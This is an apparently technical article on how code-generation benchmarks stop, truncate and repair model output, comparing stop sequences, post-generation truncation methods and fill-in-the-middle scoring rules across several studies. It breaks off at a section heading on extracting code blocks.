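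*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* uses `\n</code>`, `\n# SOLUTION END` and `\nEND SOLUTION`. These imitate the layout of the prompt, in which tags surround the code, and they work if the model continues that layout and closes the block. *Self-Infilling Code Generation* got better results on DS-1000 after adding `\nEND SOLUTION`, which makes sense because that line would cause a Python syntax error if it stayed in the program. `# SOLUTION END` is only a comment, so any harm comes from what the model writes below it.

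A model can also close the block before it has written anything. To prevent this, *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* sets the probability of `</`, the token that begins the closing tag, to zero at the start of generation. The study also bans the tokens `pass` and `...` throughout generation on both HumanEval and DS-1000, because a model might reasonably write them if it mistook the prompt for the start of an exercise. This ban goes further than a stopping rule because it changes which programs the model can write.

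### A second class or a second docstring

LeetCode, a website with programming exercises, expects each answer as a method of a class called `Solution`. In *Leetcode Hard*, a set of these problems in Python, the prompt contains the class header and the first line of the method:

```python
class Solution:
    def isMatch(self, s: str, p: str) -> bool:
```

The model starts inside the method, so `\nclass` can only match a second class, which is usually another attempt or the next exercise. `\ndef` is also less harmful in this format because helper methods are indented inside the class, so the harness keeps any that the model defines below `isMatch`. *GitHub Copilot* (2024), an evaluation of the coding assistant of that name, likewise takes the class header from LeetCode's template and inserts each suggestion in the right place.

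Chat models often write the class header themselves. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) submitted answers to LeetCode after telling the models to "write your code starting from the given code snippet", which suggests that the output included the class. If a harness applied the stop sequence `\nclass` to an answer that opens with `class Solution:`, it would find no match, because no line break precedes the word. If the model first wrote `from typing import List`, the stop sequence would match the solution's header, and only the import would remain.

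The harness therefore has to exempt the first occurrence. Ordinary stop sequences can't do this, because they end generation at the first match. The evaluator can move the header into the prompt, or let the model keep generating and then search for the marker only after the header. If a model reasons before it answers, the marker may also match in the reasoning, which is another reason to truncate after generation.

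Exempting the first match doesn't always work either. A solution that stores words in a tree may define a helper class, `TrieNode`, above `Solution`. The second `\nclass` is then the start of `Solution`, so cutting there removes the answer. It is safer to find the class that contains the entry function and search for the next class from there. Even then, the cut removes a `TrieNode` defined below `Solution`, just as cutting at `\ndef` removes `is_prime`.

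For MBPP, `\n"""` is a useful stop sequence because it marks the start of a second docstring. In a common format, the prompt is the task description between triple quotes, as All Hands, a developer of coding agents, notes in its documentation. A base model may finish one function and then generate a new task in the same format. *Self-Infilling Code Generation* includes `\n"""` in its MBPP list to stop generation at that point.

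In this format the model also writes the function header, so `\ndef` is a risky stop sequence. If the completion begins with `import math`, the first `\ndef` is the start of the answer, and generation would stop before the function is written.

Docstrings are harder to exempt than classes because triple quotes come in pairs. Suppose a model starts its answer by repeating the task:

```python

"""
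Write a function to find the n-th prime Fibonacci number.
"""
def prime_fib(n):
```

The completion begins with an empty line, so the opening quotes match the stop sequence `\n"""`. The harness has to skip both the opening and closing quotes, because if it skips only the first match, it cuts at the closing quotes and leaves an unfinished string. An ordinary multi-line string inside the function can cause the same error if its closing quotes are at the left margin.

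### Should a Java answer include helper methods?

MultiPL-E's Java marker stops generation at the end of the first method. In discussion 61 of the project's GitHub repository, a user objected that this is unfair to Java. Several of HumanEval's reference solutions contain nested functions, which Java doesn't allow, so a model may have to write a separate helper method. The user proposed markers that would let the model write several methods and stop only when it began a `main` method or reached the end of the class. They conceded that this might go against the idea of the benchmark. If it is supposed to test a single function, problems that call for nested functions may just be harder in Java.

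A maintainer agreed that a good Java solution may need more than one top-level function. But a good Python solution may too, and OpenAI's stop sequences for Python also prevent it. Java also has substitutes for nested functions, such as lambdas (short unnamed functions) and inner classes. The maintainer called this limit to one function "an artificial restriction" but kept it because it is consistent across languages.

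The rule has the same wording for every language, but it restricts Java more than Python. A Python programmer can move `is_prime` into `prime_fib` by indenting it. A Java programmer would need a class inside the method, which few people would write for such a small job, or a lambda, which can't call itself by name if it is stored in a local variable. The model also gets no indication that it should avoid a helper method. The user therefore has the better argument if the goal is to measure how well a model writes Java. The maintainer's position is easier to defend if the goal is to compare languages under one simple rule, although part of any gap between Python and Java may then come from the rule itself.

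Switching to the user's markers requires changing the test code as well as the list of stop sequences. MultiPL-E's Java test code begins with the brace that closes the method. If the model has already closed its methods, that brace closes the class instead, which leaves the `main` method outside the class, and the program doesn't compile. The evaluator would have to remove the brace.

*Explain-then-Translate* chose to allow several functions. It changed MultiPL-E's stop sequences and, for some languages, added a step that reads the completion line by line. When a function ends, this step checks the next non-empty line. If that line starts another function, the step keeps it and continues reading. Otherwise it removes that line and everything after it. For the `prime_fib` example, a rule like this would keep the helper function and cut at the stray docstring, but it would also keep the faulty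 second `is_prime`, which in Java would be a compile error. Allowing several functions therefore lets answers that need a helper method pass, but fails some that would have passed with an earlier cut.

### Deriving a list for a new language

1. Look at the last line of the prompt. If the model starts inside the function, any new function or class at the outer level comes after the answer. If the model has to write the header itself, plan to cut the text after generation and start the search behind the header.

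2. Decide whether to look for the end of the function or the start of the next item. If functions in the language normally end with a brace or `end` on a line of its own, use that line with the indentation of the function. Otherwise, list the words that can start a new item. Tabby's *Programming Languages*, a guide to adding languages to a code-completion tool, recommends all top-level keywords. In a benchmark, each one needs a line break in front of it, or it may match inside the function.

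3. Find out who writes the closing brace. Put one complete program together by hand from the prompt, a correct answer and the test code, and compile it.

4. Run the list over correct programs and discard or change every marker that matches inside one of them. MultiPL-E translates signatures, comments and tests but not solutions, so these programs have to come from somewhere else. They should include empty lines, nested functions, multi-line strings and common idioms such as Go's `struct{}`.

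5. Decide whether helper functions after the entry function count as part of the answer. If they do, the list can't contain the keyword that starts a function, and the harness needs another way to remove unfinished or repeated ones.

6. Generate a sample without stop sequences, apply the list to the raw text and read what it removes. Set the token limit explicitly, because vLLM's default is only 16 tokens. For later runs with stop sequences, vLLM's output has a `stop_reason` field that names the marker responsible, as a forum thread titled *How can I determine which specific stop token triggered the termination?* explains. A marker that ends many completions after only a few tokens is probably matching inside the answer.

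Some languages don't suit a stop list at all. A Haskell function often consists of several equations, and each one starts at the left margin with the name of the function:

```haskell
fib 0 = 0
fib 1 = 1
fib n = fib (n - 1) + fib (n - 2)
```

For Haskell, a rule that ends the function at the next unindented line would keep only the first line. Stop sequences such as `\nimport` and `\nmain` are fairly safe, but they don't cut off a new function with an ordinary name, because Haskell has no keyword like `def` to mark where a function starts.

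## Cutting the output after generation

A stop sequence can only match text. A harness that cuts the output after generation can also check which functions call each other, whether a name is already in use and whether the program compiles. The four methods below use such checks to different degrees. Each works on the prompt and completion joined, after the harness has removed any code fences.

The `prime_fib` completion from the previous sections is a useful test for them. A variant moves the correct `is_prime` from below the entry function to the top and leaves the rest alone:

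```python
def is_prime(k):              # correct
    # (body as before)
def prime_fib(n: int):        # correct
    # (body as before)
def is_prime(k):              # wrong for 1
    # (body as before)
"""Find the n-th prime."""    # stray docstring
def nth_prime(n):             # unfinished
    primes = [2, 3
```

Wen and colleagues show an output for HumanEval's `prime_fib` problem that begins with `is_prime`. The prompt for this problem ends inside `prime_fib`, so a model can put `is_prime` first only when it writes the whole program itself.

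### Keep the first function

1. Find the first line that opens a function.
2. Find the end of that function. In Python, this is the last line before the next unindented one. In a language with braces, it is the matching closing brace.
3. Delete everything after it.

In the original completion, the cut keeps `prime_fib` but removes its helper function, `is_prime`, so the first test raises a `NameError`. In the variant, the cut keeps only `is_prime`, and the program fails when the harness looks up `prime_fib`. Wen and colleagues reject the method because of this failure. Searching for the entry function by name would fix the lookup, but the cut would still remove `is_prime`.

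The method can even throw away an answer that needs no helper function. One HumanEval prompt contains a complete `encode_cyclic`, and the model has to write `decode_cyclic`. If the harness applies the method to this problem, it keeps `encode_cyclic` and deletes `decode_cyclic`.

This method is very thorough, though, when the answer is self-contained and comes at the top of the program. It removes the faulty `assert prime_fib(4) == 8` and the assignment `sum = 0`, both of which HumanEval's stop list can miss.

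### Scan for further functions

The line-by-line step in *Explain-then-Translate* allows for helper functions below the answer:

1. Read down to the end of the current function.
2. Find the next non-empty line.
3. If that line opens another function, keep it and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, delete that line and everything after it.

On both versions of the example, the scan cuts at the stray docstring, which leaves the faulty `is_prime` in place, so the completion fails.

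With only one `is_prime`, the scan would give the right verdict, but only because of the docstring. The scan doesn't check that the functions it keeps are complete. If `nth_prime` directly followed the helper function, the scan would accept the first line of `nth_prime` as a new function and keep the unfinished code, which is a syntax error.

A strict scan can also stop too early. Programmers often put a comment such as `# Check whether k is prime` above a helper function. The scan cuts the output at the comment because it isn't a function signature, which also removes the helper function. A decorator, a line starting with `@` that modifies the function below it, has the same effect.

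The scan needs two small tests for each language, one that recognizes the end of a function and one that recognizes a signature. *Explain-then-Translate* used the scan for Ruby and Bash. Its Ruby stop list still contains `\ndef`, however, so generation ends before a second top-level function begins, and the scan has no helper functions to keep. The Bash stop list has no marker for a new function, so the scan can keep helper functions in Bash output.

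The end of a Racket function is hard to find without a proper parser, so the study went back to stop strings for that language. It added one for each letter of the alphabet, made up of a line break followed by that letter, on the assumption that an unindented line starting with a letter can't be part of a function.

### Follow the calls

EvalPlus cleans output with a tool called `evalplus.sanitize`. The developer didi (2024), in *utils.py*, adapted its code for another project. That version works as follows:

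1. Try every run of two or more consecutive lines and keep the longest run that is valid Python.
2. List the imports, classes, functions and simple assignments at the top level. If a name occurs twice, keep the first definition. Skip any function without a `return` statement.
3. Start with the entry function and look for the names of other listed definitions in its code. Add those definitions, then search them in the same way until nothing new turns up.
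4. Output the imports, followed by the definitions found in step 3.

In the original completion, the longest valid run ends at the docstring because the next function is unfinished. Step 2 ignores the docstring and skips the second `is_prime` because that name already exists. `prime_fib` contains the name `is_prime`, so the correct helper function stays and the program passes. The variant also passes because the order of the functions doesn't affect the search.

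The search has blind spots. It looks for names in code, so it misses a call such as `globals()["is_prime"](a)`, where the name is inside a string. Few benchmark answers do this. Other gaps in didi's version are more likely to matter:

- A helper function may have no `return` because it only adds items to a list or produces values with `yield`. Step 2 drops it, and the entry function then fails with a `NameError`.
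- The parser gives a function with a decorator a different type from an ordinary one, and the code doesn't check for that type. An `is_prime` under `@lru_cache`, a common way to store earlier results, disappears.
- A program may create an empty table at the top level and fill it with a loop. The table survives, but the loop doesn't, so the entry function works with an empty table.
- The longest valid run may not contain the answer. If a model writes a nine-line function, a sentence of prose and then twenty lines of valid but irrelevant code, step 1 keeps the irrelevant code.

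Step 1 can also be slow. A text of 300 lines has 44,850 such runs, and the code tries to parse every one of them.

Some of this may not apply to the current EvalPlus package. The adaptation dates from July 2024, and EvalPlus lists improvements to the sanitizer in version 0.3.1, released that October. The sanitizer now returns code unchanged if it is too broken to clean, instead of returning an empty string. The answer still fails, but the evaluator can see why. The same release combined generation, cleaning and testing in one command. Cleaning had been a separate command that users could easily leave out.

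EvalPlus also has a tool, `evalplus.syncheck`, that checks whether programs are valid before and after cleaning. It should catch a cut through the middle of a function, but not a missing helper function, which causes an error only when the program runs.

A version for another language needs a parser for that language and new rules for what counts as a definition. didi's code uses tree-sitter, a library with parsers for many languages, but the code looks for categories specific to Python.

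### Compile and remove the last function

LlmFix is a tool by Wen and colleagues that fixes common errors in generated Python. Its truncation step is a short loop:

1. Compile the program.
2. If it compiles, or if only one function is left, stop.
3. Otherwise, delete the last function and return to step 1.

In both versions of the example, the first attempt fails because of the unclosed bracket in `nth_prime`. The loop deletes that function, and the rest compiles. Both copies of `is_prime` remain, so `prime_fib(1)` returns the wrong result.

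The loop is better than deleting only the last function, because earlier functions can also contain errors. In one output that Wen and colleagues print, the model finishes a pair of functions for a simple cipher and adds six functions for other ciphers. Two of the six contain unbalanced brackets and two more follow them, so the loop has to delete four functions before the program compiles. Keeping only the first function would also work badly here, because the output begins with `encode_cyclic`, which HumanEval supplies.

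Compiling is a weak test in Python. If the output calls `print(prime_fib(0))` after the function, the program compiles but then runs until the time limit. The loop also deletes only functions, so a line of prose directly below the answer still causes a syntax error after the loop has deleted every later function.

Wen and colleagues implemented LlmFix only for Python. In Go, the same loop would lead to the correct result on a translation of the `prime_fib` completion, because Go rejects a second function with the same name. The loop would delete `nth_prime`, but the code would still not compile, so the loop would also delete the faulty `isPrime` and then stop. A Python harness could do the same by treating a repeated function name as a compile error.

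However, the loop would fail in Go because the language bans unused imports. If the loop deletes a `main` function that was the only code that used `fmt`, the program still doesn't compile, so the loop goes on to delete the helper functions without fixing the error. The harness also has to compile the answer with the test code, because a second `main` causes an error only when both are present.

### What survives

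| Method | Helper function below `prime_fib` | Helper function above `prime_fib` | Either order, without the second `is_prime` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first function | keeps `prime_fib`; fails because `is_prime` is missing | keeps `is_prime`; fails because `prime_fib` is missing | fails |
| Scan for further functions | keeps `prime_fib` and both `is_prime`; fails on `prime_fib(1)` | same | passes |
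| Follow the calls | keeps `prime_fib` and the correct `is_prime`; passes | same | passes |
| Compile and remove the last function | keeps `prime_fib`, both `is_prime` and the docstring; fails on `prime_fib(1)` | same | passes |

Following the calls is the only method that passes the full example, but only because the correct `is_prime` comes first. If the faulty version came first, this method would keep it and the answer would fail. The scan and the compile loop would keep both versions, and the answer would pass because Python uses the later one.

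The same choice arises when a model defines its entry function more than once. The benchmark tests the first version if the output is cleaned by following the calls, and the last version if it is cleaned with the scan or the compile loop. The code alone doesn't show whether the later version is an extra attempt or a deliberate correction, so the evaluator has to choose a rule that suits the model and the prompt.

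In Java and C++, the name isn't enough to identify a duplicate. A program may need both `isPrime(int)` and `isPrime(long)`, and a rule that keeps only the first function with each name would delete one of them.

For Python, following the calls is the best of the four methods to build on, because it can keep a helper function and still remove a duplicate. The evaluator should first fix steps 1 and 2. The search for a valid run should cover only runs that contain the entry function, and a function that the answer calls should be kept even if it has no `return`.

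### Deleting code and repairing it

Truncation only deletes code. It can delete too much or too little, but every remaining line comes from the model, the prompt or the test code. Some harnesses also repair the program by adding code or changing what the model wrote, so the score depends partly on code that the model didn't write.

Adding a closing brace usually helps the model only a little. Athiwaratkun and colleagues add one to close a Java or C# class, which matters little because the prompt opened that class. *Explain-then-Translate* stops JavaScript generation just before the function's closing brace and puts the brace back with the test code. This normally restores only what the stop sequence removed. But if the token limit ends generation right after the final `return` statement, the added brace completes a function that the model never closed.

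Moving code can also repair it. didi's version puts all imports at the top, so if a model writes `LIMIT = math.floor(99.5)` above its `import math` and uses `LIMIT` in the entry function, the original program stops with an error but the rearranged one runs.

LlmFix makes larger changes to indentation. Wen and colleagues count the spaces at the start of each line and move the line to a multiple of four. A line with six spaces moves to four, and a line with seven moves to eight. In the following function, the `return` has seven:

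```python
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        s += x
       return s
```

Python rejects this program because the last line's indentation doesn't match any earlier level. LlmFix moves `return` into the loop, so the function returns after the first number. If the line had one fewer space, LlmFix would move it out of the loop, and the function would be correct. The output doesn't show which level `return` should have, so LlmFix's rounding rule decides whether the answer passes.

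The published pseudocode can also damage valid code. If a function is consistently indented with two spaces, the first pass moves its body to the left margin. The second pass then indents only the line after the colon, which leaves the rest of the body outside the function.

Removing an `assert` line is safe when the line is a test that the model added below its answer. An `assert` inside the function is part of the answer. If a model wrongly writes `assert n > 1` at the start of `prime_fib`, the function fails for an input of 1, and removing the line turns a real failure into a pass. If the `assert` is the only statement under an `if`, removing it leaves an empty block and causes a syntax error. A harness can avoid both problems by removing only top-level assertions.

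### Repairs that depend on error messages

LlmFix adds missing imports. Wen and colleagues built a small database of modules that models often use, along with the functions and variables in them. When a program stops with a message such as `name 'math' is not defined`, LlmFix looks up the name in the database, inserts the import and reruns the program. In one of their examples, a function that uses `hashlib` without importing it passes every test once the import is added.

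Adding missing imports is sensible in everyday programming. Many code editors suggest them, and few people would reject a good function for lack of one. In a benchmark, however, it fixes a specific mistake in some answers and gives them a second run, while answers with logic errors stay wrong.

Suppose two models each fail ten HumanEval problems that they could easily have solved, one because it omits imports and the other because it starts counting at the wrong number. A rule that adds missing imports can raise the first model's score by 6.1 percentage points but doesn't help the second. It also removes the advantage of a third model that wrote all its imports. Scores that other evaluators measured without the rule aren't comparable with the first model's repaired score.

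The repair also relies on the tests. Python reports an undefined name only when it runs the line that uses it, so the test inputs help determine which imports LlmFix adds. Pass@1 is supposed to measure one completion without feedback, but with this rule it measures a model together with a debugging tool that has access to a failed test run. Wen and colleagues compare LlmFix with other debugging tools, including one that uses a language model and information from running the program.

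Import repair can also hide a mistake in truncation. Suppose a model's answer calls its own helper function `gcd`, and the harness deletes that function. Running the answer then produces an error that `gcd` is not defined. If the database contains that name, the repair can import `gcd` from Python's `math` module. The answer passes, but the tests never run the model's helper function, which may have been wrong.

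LlmFix attempts repairs only on programs with errors, so, as Wen and colleagues point out, it never lowers a model's score. This is useful in a repair tool but makes the measurement one-sided, because failing programs can pass after repair, while programs that pass only because of excess code still pass. LlmFix's average gain of about 7.5 percentage points also combines the effects of truncation and repair.

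A harness can handle missing imports more evenly by adding the same fixed set to every program before the first run. This still changes the model's code, but it doesn't use any test results. It is better to put the imports in the prompt, so that they are part of the model's input. The Java examples in the prompts of *Explain-then-Translate* all begin with the same seven imports. A Python prompt could start with `import math` and a few other common modules, and the harness wouldn't have to add them when an answer uses them.

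## Truncation when the model fills a gap in existing code

In a fill-in-the-middle task, the model gets the code before a gap (the prefix) and the code after it (the suffix), and must fill the gap. Coding assistants face this task whenever a programmer types in the middle of a file. To score an answer, the harness joins the three parts and usually runs tests on the result. Any excess code the model writes therefore ends up between the answer and the suffix, where it is much more likely to break the program than an extra function at the end of the file.

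### Why a suffix makes stopping harder

Most code models that can fill gaps learned to do so by a method that Bavarian, Jun and colleagues tested at OpenAI in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022). They cut training documents at two random points and moved the middle to the end, using special tokens to mark the parts. A left-to-right model then has both the prefix and the suffix in its context before it generates the middle. The end-of-sequence token comes right after the middle, so the model learns to produce it once its text connects to the suffix.

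In practice, the model often produces the end token late. Many middles of different lengths can be valid, and the longer ones reduce the probability of stopping at any given point. Random sampling can also miss the token. The model then adds plausible but unnecessary text, or writes its own ending and ignores the suffix. If it copies the suffix and still doesn't stop, it can repeat the same text indefinitely. Bavarian and colleagues illustrate these failures with English sentences and find that infilling works better on code, but the same token ends the output in both cases.

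Ordinary stop sequences help little when the model fills a gap. The gap is usually inside a function, so `\ndef` matches only after the model has written past the end of that function. Stopping at the first line of the suffix works better, but it fails when the model reproduces that line with slightly different wording. It also cuts off a correct answer that contains the same line, such as `else:` or `return False`.

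Bavarian and colleagues recommend generating several samples and preferring those that end with the end-of-sequence token. This is practical for a coding assistant, but a benchmark score obtained this way isn't an ordinary pass@1, because the model gets several attempts at stopping.

### Lines and overlaps in HumanEval Infilling

HumanEval Infilling removes parts of HumanEval's reference solutions. The InCoder paper introduced the single-line and multi-line tasks. Bavarian and colleagues added the random-span task, which has ten gaps for each problem.

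| Task | Gaps | Missing code | Usual truncation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-line | 1,033 | one line | keep one line |
| Multi-line | 5,815 | several consecutive lines | keep as many lines as the reference has |
| Random-span | 1,640 | text between two random positions | remove overlap with the prefix and suffix |

The instructions for *human eval infilling*, OpenAI's harness for these tasks, call for a completion and don't mention truncation, so evaluators have to apply the truncation rules themselves before submitting the output.

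*From Output to Evaluation* (Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg, 2025) includes code for all three rules. The single-line rule skips blank lines and comments and keeps the first line of code. The multi-line rule counts the output's lines, also ignoring blank lines and comments, and cuts the output once the count reaches the number of lines in the reference. A coding assistant could not use this rule, because the length of the right answer isn't known in advance.

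Counting lines can also leave excess code in place. Suppose the reference fills a gap with two lines, but the model needs only one and then starts copying the suffix. The rule keeps the first copied line, which then appears twice in the program. A second `return total` would not affect the result, but a second `total += x` would change it.

In a random-span task, the gap can begin or end in the middle of a word. HumanEval's function `unique` returns `sorted(list(set(l)))`. Suppose the prefix ends with `return sor`, the suffix is `(l)))`, and the model writes the whole expression again. The joined line would be:

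```python
return sorsorted(list(set(l)))(l)))
```

The overlap rule deletes the longest string at the start of the output that also ends the prefix, which here is `sor`. It then deletes the longest string at the end of the output that also begins the suffix, which here is `(l)))`. This leaves `ted(list(set`, which is the missing text.

But two strings can also overlap by coincidence. If the gap in the same line is `list(set(l)` and the suffix is `))`, the correct answer ends with a closing parenthesis and the suffix begins with one. The rule deletes the parenthesis from the answer, which causes a syntax error. Checking first whether the untouched output produces valid code would prevent this false failure. The rule also finds copied text only at the end of the output, so if a model copies the suffix and then keeps writing, the copy remains.

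Some random-span failures come from how the prompt is split into tokens, so truncation can't fix them. *Code Llama* (2023), Meta's report on the CodeLlama models, gives much lower random-span scores for prompts that put the suffix before the prefix. The prefix may end partway through a token, which leaves the model to continue from an unfamiliar fragment. The report's remedy is token healing, which backs up over the last token and lets the model write it again.

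### SAFIM cuts by syntax

*Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFIM, a benchmark with 17,720 gaps in Python, Java, C++ and C# code. Each gap replaces a block of statements, the condition of an `if` or a loop, or a call to a library function. Gong and colleagues object to keeping only one line of a model's output because a correct expression can span several.

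For a missing block, their algorithm relies on the syntax tree, a parser's representation of how the parts of a program nest:

1. Put the output into the gap and parse the program.
2. Accept the output if it forms a complete block and the surrounding code keeps its original indentation or brace level.
3. Otherwise, delete the last line of the output and try again.

Unlike the compile loop in the previous section, which would accept any valid program, this algorithm checks the surrounding code. For conditions and function calls, it instead adds one character at a time until the output is a complete expression and the rest of the program fits. Taken literally, this rule would cut `b > 0` to `b`, which is also a complete expression. The software presumably avoids that mistake, since GPT-4 scored 55.2% on conditions both with and without truncation.

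Gong and colleagues ran eight models from 2022 and 2023 with and without truncation. These are the results for seven of them on missing blocks:

| Model | Pass@1, raw | Pass@1, truncated | Invalid programs, raw | Invalid programs, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B | 0.0% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 17.9% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 1.0% | 38.5% | 94.5% | 14.7% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 16.4% | 41.4% | 64.6% | 10.9% |
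| InCoder-6B | 21.8% | 25.2% | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4 | 41.7% | 42.1% | 25.4% | 22.9% |
| StarCoder | 42.7% | 44.1% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 59.7% | 60.8% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

CodeLlama-13B trails InCoder-6B by 5.4 points on raw output but leads it by 16.2 points after truncation. Gong and colleagues attribute the reversal to training, since InCoder learned mainly to fill gaps, while CodeLlama-13B learned mostly from ordinary left-to-right text and often keeps writing after a correct answer. CodeGen never learned to signal the end of its answer, so its raw score of zero is a very poor measure of its ability to write code.

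Truncation raised InCoder-6B's score on function calls from 23.9% to 48.1%, even though none of its programs had a syntax error with or without it. SAFIM compares these calls with the reference instead of running them, so even valid extra code counts against the model.

The raw scores may be somewhat too low, because Gong and colleagues chose the prompt for each model that gave the best score after truncation. For CodeGen and both CodeLlama models, that prompt gave the suffix first and then the prefix, which the model had to continue. A different prompt might have led to less excess code and a higher raw score.

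Truncation also can't correct a wrong answer. In one SAFIM problem, a loop has to append two characters of a string to a list on each pass. CodeGen-16B appended only one, then wrote more code, copied the suffix and continued with endless empty lines. The truncation algorithm removed everything except `s.append(a[i])`, and the program still failed.

### A five-line answer to a one-line gap

Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA asked whether models still need truncation if they have learned to fill gaps on request. They collected Python functions from GitHub and used another language model, Mixtral-8x22B, to split each one into a prefix, middle and suffix. After checking that the parts joined to form the original function, they had about a million examples, which they used to fine-tune three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. In the prompt, they told the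 model not to let its answer overlap with the suffix.

Each model then produced one completion per gap, always picking the most likely next token. The pass@1 scores in percent for the 7-billion-parameter models were:

| Model | Output | Single-line | Multi-line | Random-span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, before fine-tuning | raw | 47.1 | 22.4 | 0.9 |
| | truncated | 53.3 | 24.3 | 12.4 |
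| Base, fine-tuned | raw | 89.3 | 68.2 | 31.9 |
| | truncated | 85.7 | 61.3 | 43.7 |
| Instruction-tuned, fine-tuned | raw | 91.6 | 67.4 | 34.2 |
| | truncated | 88.7 | 61.0 | 43.0 |

Before fine-tuning, truncation improved the single-line, multi-line and random-span scores. After fine-tuning, it still improved the random-span scores but lowered the other two. With truncation, the fine-tuned version of the instruction-tuned model solved about 30 fewer of the 1,033 single-line tasks and about 370 fewer of the 5,815 multi-line tasks. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern after fine-tuning.

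Ahmad and colleagues explain the single-line losses with HumanEval's `even_odd_count`, which counts the even and odd digits of an integer. The reference fills the gap with `for i in str(abs(num)):`. Their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model wrote five lines instead:

```python
# from the prefix
    even_count = 0
    odd_count = 0
# from the model
    if num < 0:
        num = str(num)[1:]    # digits only
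    else:
        num = str(num)
    for i in num:
# from the suffix
        # (add 1 to the even or the odd count)
    # (return both counts)
```

This is correct. If the number is negative, the code drops the minus sign, and the loop then runs over the remaining digits. The model also stopped in the right place, because the suffix continues with the body of the loop.

The single-line rule keeps only `if num < 0:`. The program is still valid Python because the body of the missing loop becomes the body of the `if`, so a syntax check would not detect the damage. For 123, the function skips that body and returns `(0, 0)` instead of `(1, 2)`. For −12, it stops with an error because `i` is not defined. The overlap rule would have left the answer unchanged, since the answer repeats neither the end of the prefix nor the start of the suffix.

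On random spans, truncation also reversed the order of two models. The fine-tuned instruction-tuned model led the fine-tuned base model 34.2% to 31.9% on raw output but trailed it 43.0% to 43.7% after truncation. The difference after truncation was only about 11 of 1,640 tasks, too few to show that the base model is better at filling gaps. But the reversal suggests that much of the instruction-tuned model's lead on raw output came from cleaner boundaries. At the two larger sizes, the instruction-tuned model stayed ahead, but truncation reduced its lead from 1.2 to 0.5 points at one size and from 1.0 to 0.1 at the other.

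### Should the harness truncate at all?

Gong and colleagues argue that truncation makes comparisons fair, because without it a model that writes good code but can't signal the end scores close to zero. Ahmad and colleagues argue that when whole lines are missing, models with the right training should be scored on their raw output. For gaps that begin or end within a line, they recommend removing only the parts of the output that overlap with the surrounding code.

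The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. The losses Ahmad and colleagues report on whole lines come from rules that count lines, and Gong and colleagues also reject one-line truncation. Truncating by syntax seems to do little harm to a model that already stops well. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, for example, gained 1.1 points from it on missing blocks. Truncation also barely changed the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model's score on SAFIM's Python blocks, from 30.7% to 30.8%. Its score rose from 30.1% to 36.0% on conditions but fell from 72.4% to 69.6% on function calls. However, the two studies may not have truncated SAFIM output in the same way. Ahmad and colleagues describe SAFIM's rule for blocks as keeping one line, which is not the algorithm Gong and colleagues describe.

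Raw scores also need to be read with caution. The training examples of Ahmad and colleagues included random spans, blocks, conditions and function calls, the same kinds of gap as in the two benchmarks. The models may stop less reliably at other gaps, and the training data and tests were all in Python. Ahmad and colleagues also don't report whole-line scores for removing overlaps alone, so it is unclear how often that rule damages a correct answer by coincidence.

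Syntax-based truncation has a different weakness: it uses the type of the missing piece (block, condition or call), information a code editor usually doesn't have. A truncated score can therefore be higher than the success rate a programmer would see after inserting the same output unchanged. Which score is better depends on whether the benchmark is meant to test the model's ability to stop in the right place.

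For whole-line gaps, line counting is the hardest of these rules to defend, because a correct answer can lose credit for its length. Scoring the raw output is better for models trained like those in Ahmad's study. For models that can't signal the end, cutting by syntax at least gives a usable estimate of how well they write the missing code.

### Infilling evaluations in 2026

Infilling studies from 2026 have not settled on one truncation practice. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark for invented code in fill-in-the-middle tasks, cuts the output of the base models StarCoder2 and CodeLlama to the reference's number of lines. Its stated reason is that these models did not learn where to stop through instruction tuning, and it names no other models whose output it cuts this way. But instruction tuning is a poor guide to whether a model can stop. In Ahmad's study, the instruction-tuned models needed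 truncation until they were trained to fill gaps, and after the same training the base models no longer needed it when filling in whole lines. *Delulu* also reports that the output of the smallest instruction-tuned model in its comparison often rambles on.

*Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) keeps only the first generated line on single-line tasks. It tests a diffusion model, which fills a set number of blank positions instead of writing from left to right. The gap always has 64 positions, so its size doesn't reveal the answer's length, and some of the output is usually surplus. A valid five-line answer would fail under this rule, as `even_odd_count` did.

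Two other papers on diffusion models, *DreamOn* (2026) and *Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), report using the official evaluation software for HumanEval Infilling. This identifies the tests but not the truncation rule, because OpenAI's instructions leave any truncation to whoever runs the evaluation.

The model can also mark the boundaries itself. In *From Completion to Editing*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) prompt chat models to first repeat the lines to be changed and then write the replacement. The harness can then replace the old code without having to infer where the answer ends. With this format, DeepSeek-V3's exact-match score on CrossCodeEval, a benchmark of code completion across files, rose from 39.0% to 56.1% without extra training. Better boundaries may not account for the whole gain, because repeating the old lines also makes the model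 process the surrounding code again.

*C3-Bench* (2026) tests separately whether a model stops in the right place. In 909 of its 2,195 tasks, the model has to fill in part of a line, a given number of lines or a particular kind of block. For these tasks, the harness checks only the extent of the answer, not whether the code works. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder got the extent right in 8.0% of cases with 1.5 billion parameters and in 5.0% with 7 billion. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 200,000 examples of such requests reached 66.8%.

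## Stopping and extraction for chat, reasoning and diffusion models

Stop lists for base models are designed for output that begins with code, usually inside the entry function. A chat model often begins with a sentence and an opening code fence, then writes the whole function, including its header. If a harness applies HumanEval's stop list to such a response, `\ndef` matches the function header, and only the introductory sentence and the opening fence remain. The marker `\n#` can end the response even earlier, because Markdown headings also start with `#`.

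Some evaluators still apply base-model rules to newer systems. All Hands documents an evaluator for coding agents on HumanEval that was adapted from a harness for base models. It scans the solution for `class`, `def` and similar words at the start of a line and keeps only the code before the first match. Taken literally, this rule would keep only the import from a solution that starts with `import math` and then defines a function.

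### First block, last block or all of them

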